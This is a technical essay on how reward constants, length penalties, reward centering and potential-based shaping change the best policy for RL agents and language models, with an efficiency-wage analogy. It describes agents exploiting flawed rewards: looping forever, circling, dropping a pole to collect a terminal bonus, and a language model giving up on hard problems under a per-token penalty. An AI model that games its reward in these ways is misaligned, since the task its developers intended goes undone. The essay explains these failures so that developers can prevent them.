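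*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the positive formula with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An imitator could instead go from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps for both the expert and the imitator, so the best estimate of $D$ for that move is ½. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the imitator's, so its $D$ is ⅔. The step back never appears in the demonstrations and earns almost nothing.

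In base-10 logarithms, the rewards are about 0.30 for moving from 1 to 2 and 0.48 for reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the longer route has a return of 1.06. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. If the discriminator stopped learning at this point, an agent that went back and forth forever would get a return of about 15.

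Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the reward's sign alone by freezing an untrained discriminator so that $D$ was ½ at every step. The agent then received the same positive reward at each step whatever it did, and it never used the expert's demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrations directly.

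The same formula fails when the agent should finish quickly. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, and in another it had to push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to reproduce the behaviour. It succeeded once Kostrikov and colleagues used the discriminator to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of fixing that reward at zero.

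Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when looping pays under a perfect discriminator that gives $R$ for each expert action and 0 for any other. Just before finishing, the agent can give up the final reward and alternate between non-expert and expert actions. It loses $R$ now and gains $R$ on every second step from the next one onward. Looping is at least as good as finishing if

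$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \ge 1$$

which holds for any $\gamma$ of about 0.618 or more. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop is worth almost 50 times the reward it gives up.

Jena and colleagues then compared the formulas in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode can end early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end early in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, any of which ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, reaching the goal or touching lava ends the episode. The table gives the share of successful episodes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

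| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, always positive | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-\log 0.5$, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\log D$, always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| $\log 0.5$, constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward after the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

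With the positive formula, episodes always ran until the time limit. A constant negative reward solved Empty every time without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In RedBlueDoors, the same constant never led to success, as one would expect if the agent went straight to the blue door. In GoToDoor it succeeded 38% of the time. (The text of the paper gives 25% and explains it by the agent opening the nearest of the four doors.)

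The learned negative reward did much better than the constant one wherever there were wrong exits, so information from the demonstrations partly offset the incentive to leave early. In GoToDoor, the learned negative reward led to shorter episodes on average than the formula that can take either sign, and a slightly lower success rate (0.93 against 0.97). Jena and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias towards termination, but the gap in success rates is weak support because each rate comes from 60 test episodes.

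Kostrikov and colleagues assigned a learned reward to the state after the episode ends, but this method worked poorly in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues argue that it can reward the agent for ending the episode whether it takes the right exit or a wrong one. However, they tested their own version of Kostrikov's method with a different learning algorithm, so the original might have done better.

The formula that can take either sign did best, or tied for best, in all five of Jena and colleagues' tasks. But Kostrikov and colleagues report that it too can make agents end episodes early. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so $D$ is low and most rewards are negative. This caused worse policies and unstable training in tasks where the agent needs to survive. The two results are compatible because Jena and colleagues' tasks all reward finishing,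 so an early push to end the episode would do less harm there.

Implementations of the same algorithm can also have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests in which the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Across 15 runs, two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 test but did worse than random actions in the −1 test. A third implementation succeeded in the −1 test and failed in the +1 test. A good score in a task of varying length may therefore show only that the implementation's bias suits the task.

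### Rewards learned from preferences

Developers also train reward models from human judgements, and this leaves the constant undetermined. A person compares two segments of behaviour, and the usual model of their choice is

$$P(\text{person prefers segment 1}) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\text{segment 1}} \hat{r} - \sum_{\text{segment 2}} \hat{r}\right)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward for a step and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. If both segments have $n$ steps, adding $c$ to the reward for every step raises both sums by $nc$, and the difference stays the same. The reward models $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{r} + c$ predict every preference equally well, so the data can't show which is right. The constant the developer ends up with then depends on incidental details, such as the starting values of the network. If the agent can end the episode, that constant may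 decide whether it should.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* discusses a partial remedy, which is to continue a segment past the end of the episode and give the extra steps a reward of zero. Suppose one segment has three ordinary steps and another has one ordinary step followed by two extra steps. Adding $c$ to every ordinary step raises the first sum by $3c$ and the second by only $c$. This changes the predicted preference, so the data contain some information about $c$.

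Knox and colleagues tested the effect of including steps after the end of an episode, using 30 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated preferences. The simulated raters judged each action by how far it fell short of the best one, so the best action in every state should have had a learned score of 0. Including the extra steps moved these scores significantly closer to 0 for every training set size, but they still didn't reach it.

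In tasks without discounting, an agent can use the learned scores in two ways. It can maximise their sum over time, or it can take the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. An agent that maximises the sum will repeat a loop back to an earlier state forever if the loop's total score is positive. If every loop has a negative total, it does better to end the episode. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

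Developers often avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. Knox and colleagues suggest that developers may have adopted this practice partly because learned rewards worked poorly when episode length varied.

For a language model that writes one reply at a time, the undetermined constant is usually harmless. In the method used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following predecessor to ChatGPT, each token receives a reward of 0 until the reply is complete, when the reward model scores the whole reply. Adding a constant to the scores therefore changes every episode's total reward by the same amount, regardless of the reply's length, and the baseline removes it.

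The constant matters if the developer adds up the scores over a whole conversation. Suppose a reward model gives typical replies a score of 2. A conversation with ten such replies totals 20 and one with three totals 6, so training favours whatever keeps the user talking. Subtracting 4 from every score fits the preference data equally well, but the totals become −20 and −6, so training favours ending the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that systems such as ChatGPT hold conversations but learned from rewards for one reply at a time. They criticise this choice as unexplained, but it prevents the constant from affecting conversation length.

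### Charges per token and per turn

A developer who wants shorter answers can charge a language model a small amount $k$ for each token. This is a negative per-step constant, and the model can stop paying it by ending the answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and that working through a problem takes $n$ tokens and succeeds with probability $p$. An attempt has an expected score of $p - kn$, while giving up at once scores about 0. Making the attempt is better only if

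$$p > kn$$

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer or giving up scores 0, and each token subtracts 0.0002, then 1,000 tokens of reasoning subtract 0.2. The expected score for an attempt is 0.7 on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, but −0.1 on one that it solves 10% of the time, where the best policy is to give up. The penalty can therefore stop the model from attempting the problems it most needs to practise, as well as trimming unnecessary words.

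Group baselines can make this worse. If four answers to a hard problem are all wrong and there is no length penalty, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose the answers have 100, 300, 500 and 700 tokens and the developer subtracts 0.0001 per token. The scores become −0.01, −0.03, −0.05 and −0.07. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The shortest wrong answer's advantage is almost as large as the 1.73 that a single correct answer received in the earlier example of four answers.

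Reducing the charge doesn't help in such a group. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so any charge above zero gives the same advantages. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be only 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, and a smaller charge would bring them even closer to zero.

The developer could instead apply the per-step penalty only to correct answers. An attempt then has an expected score of $p(1-kn)$, which is positive as long as the total penalty is less than 1, so trying is better than giving up. A group of wrong answers again has no effect on training, and shorter correct answers still score higher than longer ones.

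A penalty per turn has the same effect on an agent that can use tools for as long as it likes before submitting its work. Suppose a coding agent loses 0.05 per turn and scores 1 for successful work. If running the tests once more would raise its chance of success from 80% to 84%, the expected gain of 0.04 is less than the 0.05 penalty, so the best policy is to submit without running them again. If the tests would raise the chance to 90%, the best policy is to run them.

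These calculations identify the best policy under a per-step penalty, but training may not reach it. A model that never gives up during training produces no examples of giving up for the algorithm to reinforce. Its answers might keep getting shorter for a long time before its accuracy begins to fall.

### Centering rewards when episodes end

Reward centering has benefits, but it doesn't suit every task. When the agent can end the episode, subtracting the average reward can remove the only information the agent has. In the maze, where each step earns −1, the average reward is also −1, so centering makes every reward zero and the agent has no reason to leave. In the pole-balancing task with a reward of +1 per step, centering also makes every reward zero, so an agent that drops the pole at once does as well as one that balances it for an hour.

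With other rewards, centering can replace the developer's goal with a different one. In the earlier choice between quitting for 0, finishing in 2 steps for 10 and finishing in 10 steps for 12, an agent that starts with the slow finish averages 1.2 per step. Subtracting 1.2 from every reward changes the three returns to −1.2, 7.6 and 0, so the agent switches to the quick finish. The average then rises to 5 per step and the returns become −5, 0 and −38, so the agent stays with the quick finish.

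The centered agent has learned to maximise reward per step instead of reward per episode. This could be what the developer wants if a new episode begins as soon as the last one ends, since five quick finishes earn 50 in the time one slow finish earns 12. But if each episode is a separate job that the agent should do as well as possible, the slow finish is better and centering has produced the wrong policy.

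An inaccurate estimate of the average reward can also change the best policy. In an episodic task, the offset of $k/(1-\gamma)$ that Naik and colleagues derived for continuing tasks becomes a penalty or bonus of the same size for ending the episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, underestimating the average reward by 0.1 adds 10 to the penalty for ending the episode.

A developer can safely get some of the benefit of a constant reward offset by subtracting an average return as a baseline in the policy-gradient update, which doesn't penalize the agent for longer episodes.

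## Which added rewards are safe: potential-based shaping

Developers often want to add extra rewards, usually because the reward for finishing a task comes so late that the agent rarely receives it. This is called reward shaping, and it can change the best policy just as a per-step constant can. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

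Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move earns −1, except for the last move into the goal, which earns 100. If the developer adds 3 for every move to the right except the last, a move right and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent does best to go back and forth forever. Subtracting 3 for every move to the left fixes this, because a round trip then earns −2, as it did originally.

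### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The developer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In potential-based shaping, the added reward is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, these rewards don't change which policies are best.

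Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$. On the first step the agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. On the second it pays back $\Phi(s_1)$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel. The same happens at every state in between, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

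In a continuing task with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Shaping therefore changes every return from $s_0$ by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. The same argument applies to any later state $s$, so the value of every action there changes by $-\Phi(s)$ and the actions keep their ranking. This holds for every policy, as Klassen notes, so a policy whose value is 2 below the best is still 2 below it after shaping.

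The discount factor in the formula is essential. Suppose two states have potentials of 0 and 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Moving from the first to the second earns 9. Moving back earns −10 one step later, which is worth −9 at the start, so the round trip earns nothing. If the developer left out $\gamma$, the outward move would earn 10 and the agent could gain 1 from every round trip.

### Why other forms carry no guarantee

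Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if an added reward can't be written as a difference of potentials, it changes the best policy in some task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, but any other change may lead to a worse policy unless the developer makes further assumptions about the task.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Slides from Brown University (2024) start by requiring the added rewards to sum to zero around every cycle of states, since otherwise the agent might gain reward by going in circles. Suppose this holds and the agent can get from any state to any other. Then any two routes from one state to another have the same total added reward, because each forms a cycle when combined with the same return route. The developer can therefore set one state's potential to 0 and define every other state's potential as the total added reward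 on the way there from that state. The added reward for each move is then the new state's potential minus the old state's.

Other added rewards can be safe in a particular task. In the maze with a reward of −1 per step, adding 0.5 per step left the quickest way out as the best policy. Grześ gives another case, in which the expected added reward is the same for every action in every state. For example, a developer might add 1 when the agent lands in state A and subtract 1 when it lands in state B. If every action leads to A or B with equal probability, the addition averages zero and leaves the best policy unchanged. If one action made A slightly more likely, the addition would favour that action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a developer who trains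 an agent by trial and error usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it helps to have a form that is safe whatever those probabilities are.

### What happens at the end of an episode

In an episodic task, $N$ is finite, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't disappear. The agent's actions affect when and where the episode ends, so this term can change the best policy.

Grześ gives an example with two final states, where entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100. The developer gives them potentials of 1,000 and 10, and gives the state before them a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers the final state that originally earned 0. This reversal happens for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

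His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, which restores the rewards of 0 and 100. He had earlier proposed setting the last added reward to zero. That fails because the potential of the second-to-last state stays in the agent's total reward, so the agent could still gain by finishing from a state with a high potential.

Grześ also applies the rule to time limits. If the developer cuts an episode off, the last state has a potential of zero in that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others. He assumes that the algorithm treats the value of this state as zero. An algorithm that instead keeps the state's estimated value, as Reda and colleagues' did, should also keep its potential. Shaping lowers the value of the next state $s'$ by $\Phi(s')$, and the added $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels that reduction after discounting.

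### Repairing the per-step constant

A per-step constant $c$ has the safe form if some potential satisfies $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = c$ for every move. Giving every state the same potential turns this into $(\gamma - 1)\Phi = c$, so

$$\Phi = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant reward $c$ is equivalent to shaping with the same potential in every state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, that potential is −10, and each move earns a shaping reward of $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$. The policy-invariance theorem therefore applies to the constant in a discounted continuing task.

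In an episodic task, the plain constant fails because it gives the final state a potential of −10 as well. The leftover term, $-\gamma^N c/(1-\gamma)$, is the exit charge from the previous section. To remove it, the developer sets the final potential to zero. The added reward on the last step is then

$$\gamma \times 0 - \left(-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

So the developer adds $c$ at every step except the last, and $c/(1-\gamma)$ on the last step in place of $c$. For an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted total is

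$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{N-1}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{N-1}\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

which doesn't depend on $N$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, the last payment is 10. The table gives discounted values at the start of the episode.

| Steps in episode | Total from plain constant | Payments before the last step | Last payment of 10 | Repaired total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
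| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 3.44 | 6.56 | 10 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 8.65 | 1.35 | 10 |

The repair also works for negative constants. In the earlier example, the learner can quit in 1 step for 0, finish in 2 steps for 10 or finish in 10 steps for 12. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the reward on the last step, the three returns are 0, 9.9 and 11.0. Adding −0.5 at every step changes them to −0.5, 8.9 and 6.2, which makes the quick finish best. If the amount added on the last step is −50 instead of −0.5, the returns are −50, −40.1 and −39.0, and the slow finish is best again.

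The final added reward must follow every kind of ending, including failure. If a developer gives it only for success, it becomes a completion bonus. The formula also needs $\gamma$ below 1, since otherwise $c/(1-\gamma)$ is infinite.

An employer could do the same by paying out the rest of a salary on departure. Suppose a worker earns 1 a month and discounts each month of delay by a factor of 0.9, so a salary paid forever is worth 10. If the employer pays 10 in the month the worker leaves, the salary is worth 10 whether the worker leaves after one month or twenty. The salary then gives the worker no reason to stay or leave, though performance pay still might. Severance pay is normally much smaller than this, so leaving a well-paid job usually costs the worker something. The negative version is like a lease under which a tenant who leaves early immediately owes the remaining rent.

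### The same best policy, a different course of learning

A constant with this repair doesn't change which policy is best, but it can still affect learning. Wiewiora (2003) worked out how in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two Q-learning agents. The first receives the added rewards and starts with some estimates $Q$. The second receives only the original rewards, but its starting estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state $s$.

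Suppose both agents have the same experience and the gap between their estimates is still $\Phi(s)$. The first agent's error on the next step is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

which is the second agent's error. Both agents make the same change, so the gap stays at $\Phi(s)$ after every step. It is also the same for every action in a state. If the agents choose by comparing the estimates within a state, as nearly all do, they therefore choose each action with the same probability. The earlier result that a constant in a continuing task amounts to starting every estimate at $-c/(1-\gamma)$ is a special case.

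Wiewiora warned that a poor choice of potential can make learning very slow. If an agent's starting estimates are too low, the time it needs to reach a goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic tasks, optimistic starting estimates reduce this to polynomial growth.

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the repaired constant is equivalent to starting every estimate at −10 while keeping the value after the episode ends at 0. The first time the agent ends an episode for a reward of 0, the estimate for that action rises towards 0. Untried actions still have estimates of −10, so the agent tends to repeat the ending. A plain positive constant favours long episodes, but the repaired one can at first attract the agent to any ending it finds. A repaired negative constant at first makes every ending look bad, including the goal.

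Müller and Kudenko's experiments fit this account. They trained a deep Q-network to balance a pole on a cart, with a potential that was higher when the pole was more upright, and added a constant repaired in this way. When the constant was zero or negative, the agent learned faster than without shaping. When it was positive, the agent's performance stayed close to zero. At their discount factor of 0.99, a constant of 1 gives a reward of about 100 when the pole falls. The agent probably learned to drop the pole to collect that reward, although this is not the best policy.

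In a grid maze with a reward of −1 per step and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal, a constant of about 1 cancelled the step penalty and made the final shaping reward about 20. In some runs the agent learned the shortest route very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a cell where the 250-step limit had once ended an episode, because it had received the final shaping reward there too. Müller and Kudenko did not see this problem in MountainCar, where a constant of 1 gave the best results.

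How well even an ideal potential works depends on the agent's starting estimates. If $\Phi(s)$ equals the value of $s$ under the best policy, the expected shaped reward is exactly 0 for the best actions and negative for all others, so an agent would only need to look one step ahead. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With starting estimates of 0, the agent learned quickly, but with estimates of −1 or 1, it hadn't found the best policy after 100,000 steps.

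Small improvements can also earn a negative reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from a potential of 10 to 10.5 adds $0.9 \times 10.5 - 10 = -0.55$. The potential has to rise by more than about 1.1 for the added reward to be positive. The negative reward doesn't change the best policy, but it can mislead an agent that hasn't yet learned what follows.

Policy-gradient methods don't start from a table of value estimates, so shaping affects them differently. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the return from a state $s$ onward by $-\Phi(s)$. This is the same as subtracting a baseline of $\Phi(s)$, so it affects only the noise in the gradient estimates. In GRPO, every answer in a group starts from the same state, so shaping shifts all their scores equally. Subtracting the group mean removes this shift, so shaping a language-model agent's rewards this way leaves its updates unchanged.

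Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback for agents that need guidance. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that if the only original reward is for reaching a goal, every episode from the same start that misses the goal has the same shaped return, whether the agent nearly reached the goal or went in the wrong direction. They keep the final potentials and train two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the second learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. Shaping can then change which policy is best under the first learner's rewards without changing the policy that the second eventually learns.

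### Exploration bonuses

A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states usually depends on what the agent has done before, so it isn't just a difference between the potentials of two states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to most such bonuses. The agent receives the bonuses until the last step, when the developer subtracts all of them, adjusted for discounting. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the bonuses on the first three steps of a four-step episode are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Discounted to the start of the episode, they total 1.72. The deduction on the fourth step is 2.36, which also discounts to 1.72.

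The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Then, at any point in the episode, the bonuses already collected are fixed and the deduction will cancel all later ones, so no action can change the total. The assumption excludes rewards for "empowerment", which depend partly on what the agent could do next.

The deduction can be very large in long episodes. With a constant bonus of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 5.2 in a 5-step episode and 64 in a 20-step one, because a later deduction is discounted more and must be larger to cancel the early bonuses. A final reward of $+10$ in place of the deduction would also make the total bonus independent of episode length, but the total would be 10 instead of 0. Forbes and colleagues worried that a large deduction would teach an agent to see states near the end of an episode as bad, when the goal is often there. In a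 second version, they first subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so the expected deduction is zero.

They tested both versions in DoorKey, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for a state shrank with each visit during the episode. The table shows how many training steps the agent needed to learn the task, with the average episode length afterwards in brackets.

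| Reward | Small bonus, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Large bonus, $\gamma = 0.995$ |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million (35.9) | never (634.8) |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million (37.3) | 6.07 million (62.0) |
| Bonus with deduction | 2.29 million (37.1) | never (634.7) |
| Bonus minus average, with deduction | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.26 million (51.2) |

The large bonus was five times the small one and changed the best policy more often. With the large bonus, learners solved the task fastest when the average was subtracted and never solved it with the plain version, although both versions have the same guarantee. At the small size, the plain version led to the fastest learning but also the longest episodes.

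The results were similar in a task where the agent must walk along a cliff without falling. With a plain random-network-distillation bonus, the agent kept exploring and didn't reach the goal. The simple deduction didn't help, but the version that subtracted the average did as well as training without a bonus.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the deduction doesn't have to wait until the end. The guarantee holds as long as the developer subtracts each bonus exactly once in total, with the right adjustment for discounting, and never before the agent receives it. Subtracting it immediately would leave nothing to guide the agent, so the developer has to choose a delay. Some of the other schedules tested in the paper did better than both the original method and the plain bonus.

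## When fixed pay changes how hard people work

Fixed pay affects effort if bad work can end the job. Salaries ordinarily stop when the job ends, so a worker with a higher salary has more to lose. This incentive would disappear if the employer paid out the rest of the salary on departure. The linear contract leaves out the risk of losing the salary, along with workers' wish to repay a generous wage and the effects of wealth and past pay.

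### The wage that prevents shirking

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, consider employers who can't infer effort from output but sometimes catch workers who make no effort. Their model uses continuous time, but a version with discrete periods is easier to follow and gives a condition of the same form.

In each period the worker receives a wage $w$ and either works, at a cost of $k$, or shirks, at no cost. The employer catches a shirker with probability $q$ and dismisses them. From the next period on, a dismissed worker's prospects are worth $U$. A worker who always works keeps the job forever, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ the job is worth

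$$V = \frac{w-k}{1-\gamma}$$

Shirking for one period saves $k$, but with probability $q$ the worker has $U$ instead of $V$ from the next period on. Working is at least as good if

$$\gamma q\,(V - U) \ge k$$

Substituting for $V$ gives the no-shirking condition:

$$w \ge k + (1-\gamma)\left(U + \frac{k}{\gamma q}\right)$$

For a worker who intends to work, the participation constraint requires only $w \ge k + (1-\gamma)U$. To satisfy the no-shirking condition, the wage must exceed that minimum by at least $(1-\gamma)k/(\gamma q)$.

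Suppose $k = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $q = 0.5$ and $U = 0$. Participation requires a wage of at least 1, and effort requires a wage of at least about 1.22.

| Wage | Value of always working | Value of always shirking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.82 | Shirk |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2 | Shirk |
| 1.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 | Equal |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2.73 | Work |

A raise from 1.1 to 1.5 adds 4 to the value of working but only 0.73 to the value of shirking, because a worker who doesn't shirk collects the raise for longer. In the linear contract, the same raise would add the same amount to both.

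The premium depends on how much the worker fears dismissal. If the employer catches shirkers only 10% of the time, the necessary wage rises to 2.11. If the worker is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 and the original 50% chance of detection, it rises to 3. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's version, workers sometimes leave for unrelated reasons such as moving house, which also raises the wage because someone who will soon leave anyway has less to lose.

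A worker who receives the premium is better off than outside the job, so the participation constraint is slack. Krulce (1992), in *Efficiency Wages and Executive Compensation*, doubts that this happens often. He proves that the best contract leaves the worker no surplus if the worker's risk aversion doesn't increase with the action taken. In his computer simulations of other cases, the best contract left no surplus more than 96% of the time for every combination of parameters he tried. But Shapiro and Stiglitz's employers have fewer options, because they can't tie pay to output. Krulce also concedes that his model omits the costs of gathering information and making decisions, and that surpluses may be more common once these are counted.

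A bond would be cheaper than the premium. The worker hands over a sum in advance and forfeits it if caught shirking. In the example, a wage of 1 would be enough if the worker posted a bond of 2.22 and the employer paid interest on it. Shapiro and Stiglitz argue that employers rarely use bonds because many workers don't have the money and because an employer can keep the bond by falsely accusing the worker of shirking. Low starting pay followed by large rises is a hidden bond with the same weakness, since it tempts the employer to dismiss workers just before the rises. Akerlof and Katz analysed careers without explicit bonds and found several stylised cases in which paying a premium costs the firm less than tolerating shirking in the early years.

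### Dismissal and termination

The survival bonus in simulated walking has the same structure. Suppose a robot can take a careful step, which has an energy penalty of 1, or a careless one, which has no penalty but makes it fall half the time. The robot receives a bonus at every step, and a fall ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the careful step is better only if the bonus is above 1.22. The bonus is the same for both kinds of step, but a careless robot receives it for fewer steps on average.

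The calculation that showed a per-step constant is equivalent to an exit charge therefore applies to wages too. A wage of 1.5 is worth 15 to a worker who never leaves, and a dismissed worker loses whatever part of that they haven't yet received. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers offer the lowest unemployment benefits the law allows, even to workers who are very averse to risk, because any benefit makes dismissal less painful and so raises the wage needed to prevent shirking.

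The likeness ends at the value of $U$. A worker's prospects after dismissal depend on what other employers pay and how long it takes to find another job. If every employer raises wages, dismissal becomes less of a threat and the incentive disappears. But higher wages also reduce the number of workers that firms want to hire, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly again. Shapiro and Stiglitz combine these effects in one condition:

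$$w \ge e + \bar{w} + \frac{e}{q}\left(\frac{b}{u} + r\right)$$

Here $e$ is the cost of effort, $\bar{w}$ the unemployment benefit, $b$ the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, $u$ the unemployment rate and $r$ the interest rate. In continuous time, $q$ is a rate of detection instead of a probability per period. With $e = 1$, no benefit, $q = 0.5$ a year, and $b$ and $r$ both 0.1 a year, the necessary wage is 2.2 at 20% unemployment, 3.2 at 10% and 5.2 at 5%. The wage rises as unemployment falls, and grows without limit as unemployment approaches zero. Acemoglu (2024) explains in *Efficiency Wages*, his MIT lecture slides, that this is the sense in which unemployment disciplines workers.

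In reinforcement learning, the value of a terminal state is zero by convention. No market sets it, so it stays zero even if every other developer doubles the survival bonus. The developer can also change it at will. If the robot's terminal value is −2.22 instead of 0, a bonus of 1 is enough to make careful steps worthwhile, and at −12.22 the developer needs no bonus. These penalties encourage care as a bond would, but the robot needs no savings, and the developer gains nothing by imposing a penalty unfairly.

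In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers who could immediately find an equally good job would always shirk. A reinforcement learner also restarts immediately after each episode, often from the same position, but the survival bonus still has an effect because the return excludes rewards from later episodes. If the developer treated training as one continuing task and counted the rewards after each restart, $U$ would equal $V$ in the robot example. The careless step would then be better whatever the bonus, consistent with the rule that a constant doesn't affect the best policy in a continuing task.

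Workers in the model also know the wage and the risk of dismissal before they choose, whereas the simulated character has to learn their equivalents by falling. That is probably why a large bonus left it standing still.

### Effort in return for a generous wage

The threat of dismissal can't explain extra effort in a job that ends today. In 1982 the economist George Akerlof proposed that employment is partly an exchange of gifts, in which the firm pays more than it has to and the worker does more than the minimum. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl tested this in a laboratory market in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (1993). Buyers made price offers, and a seller who accepted one then chose the quality of the good. Sellers had no financial reason to provide more than the lowest quality. Buyers still offered prices well above the market-clearing level in the hope of better quality, and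 on average sellers provided it.

*Reciprocity and the Effectiveness of Optimal Agency Contracts* (Kuang and Moser, 2009) used a similar game with 80 business students. Each employer offered a wage between 20 and 120, and the worker who accepted it chose an effort from 0.1 to 1. The employer's profit was the effort multiplied by the difference between 120 and the wage. Full effort cost the worker 18 and the lowest effort cost nothing. The players stayed anonymous and received new identification numbers each round, so nobody could build a personal reputation.

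In a separate market, employers could offer only a contract that paid 38 for full effort and 15 for anything less. A worker who cared only about money would choose full effort because it would bring a gain of 20, compared with 15 for the lowest effort.

| Contract | Average effort | Share choosing lowest effort | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, predicted | 0.1 | 100% | 10 |
| Fixed wage, observed | 0.41 | 26% | 23 |
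| Pay tied to output, predicted | 1 | 0% | 82 |
| Pay tied to output, observed | 0.74 | 21% | 63 |

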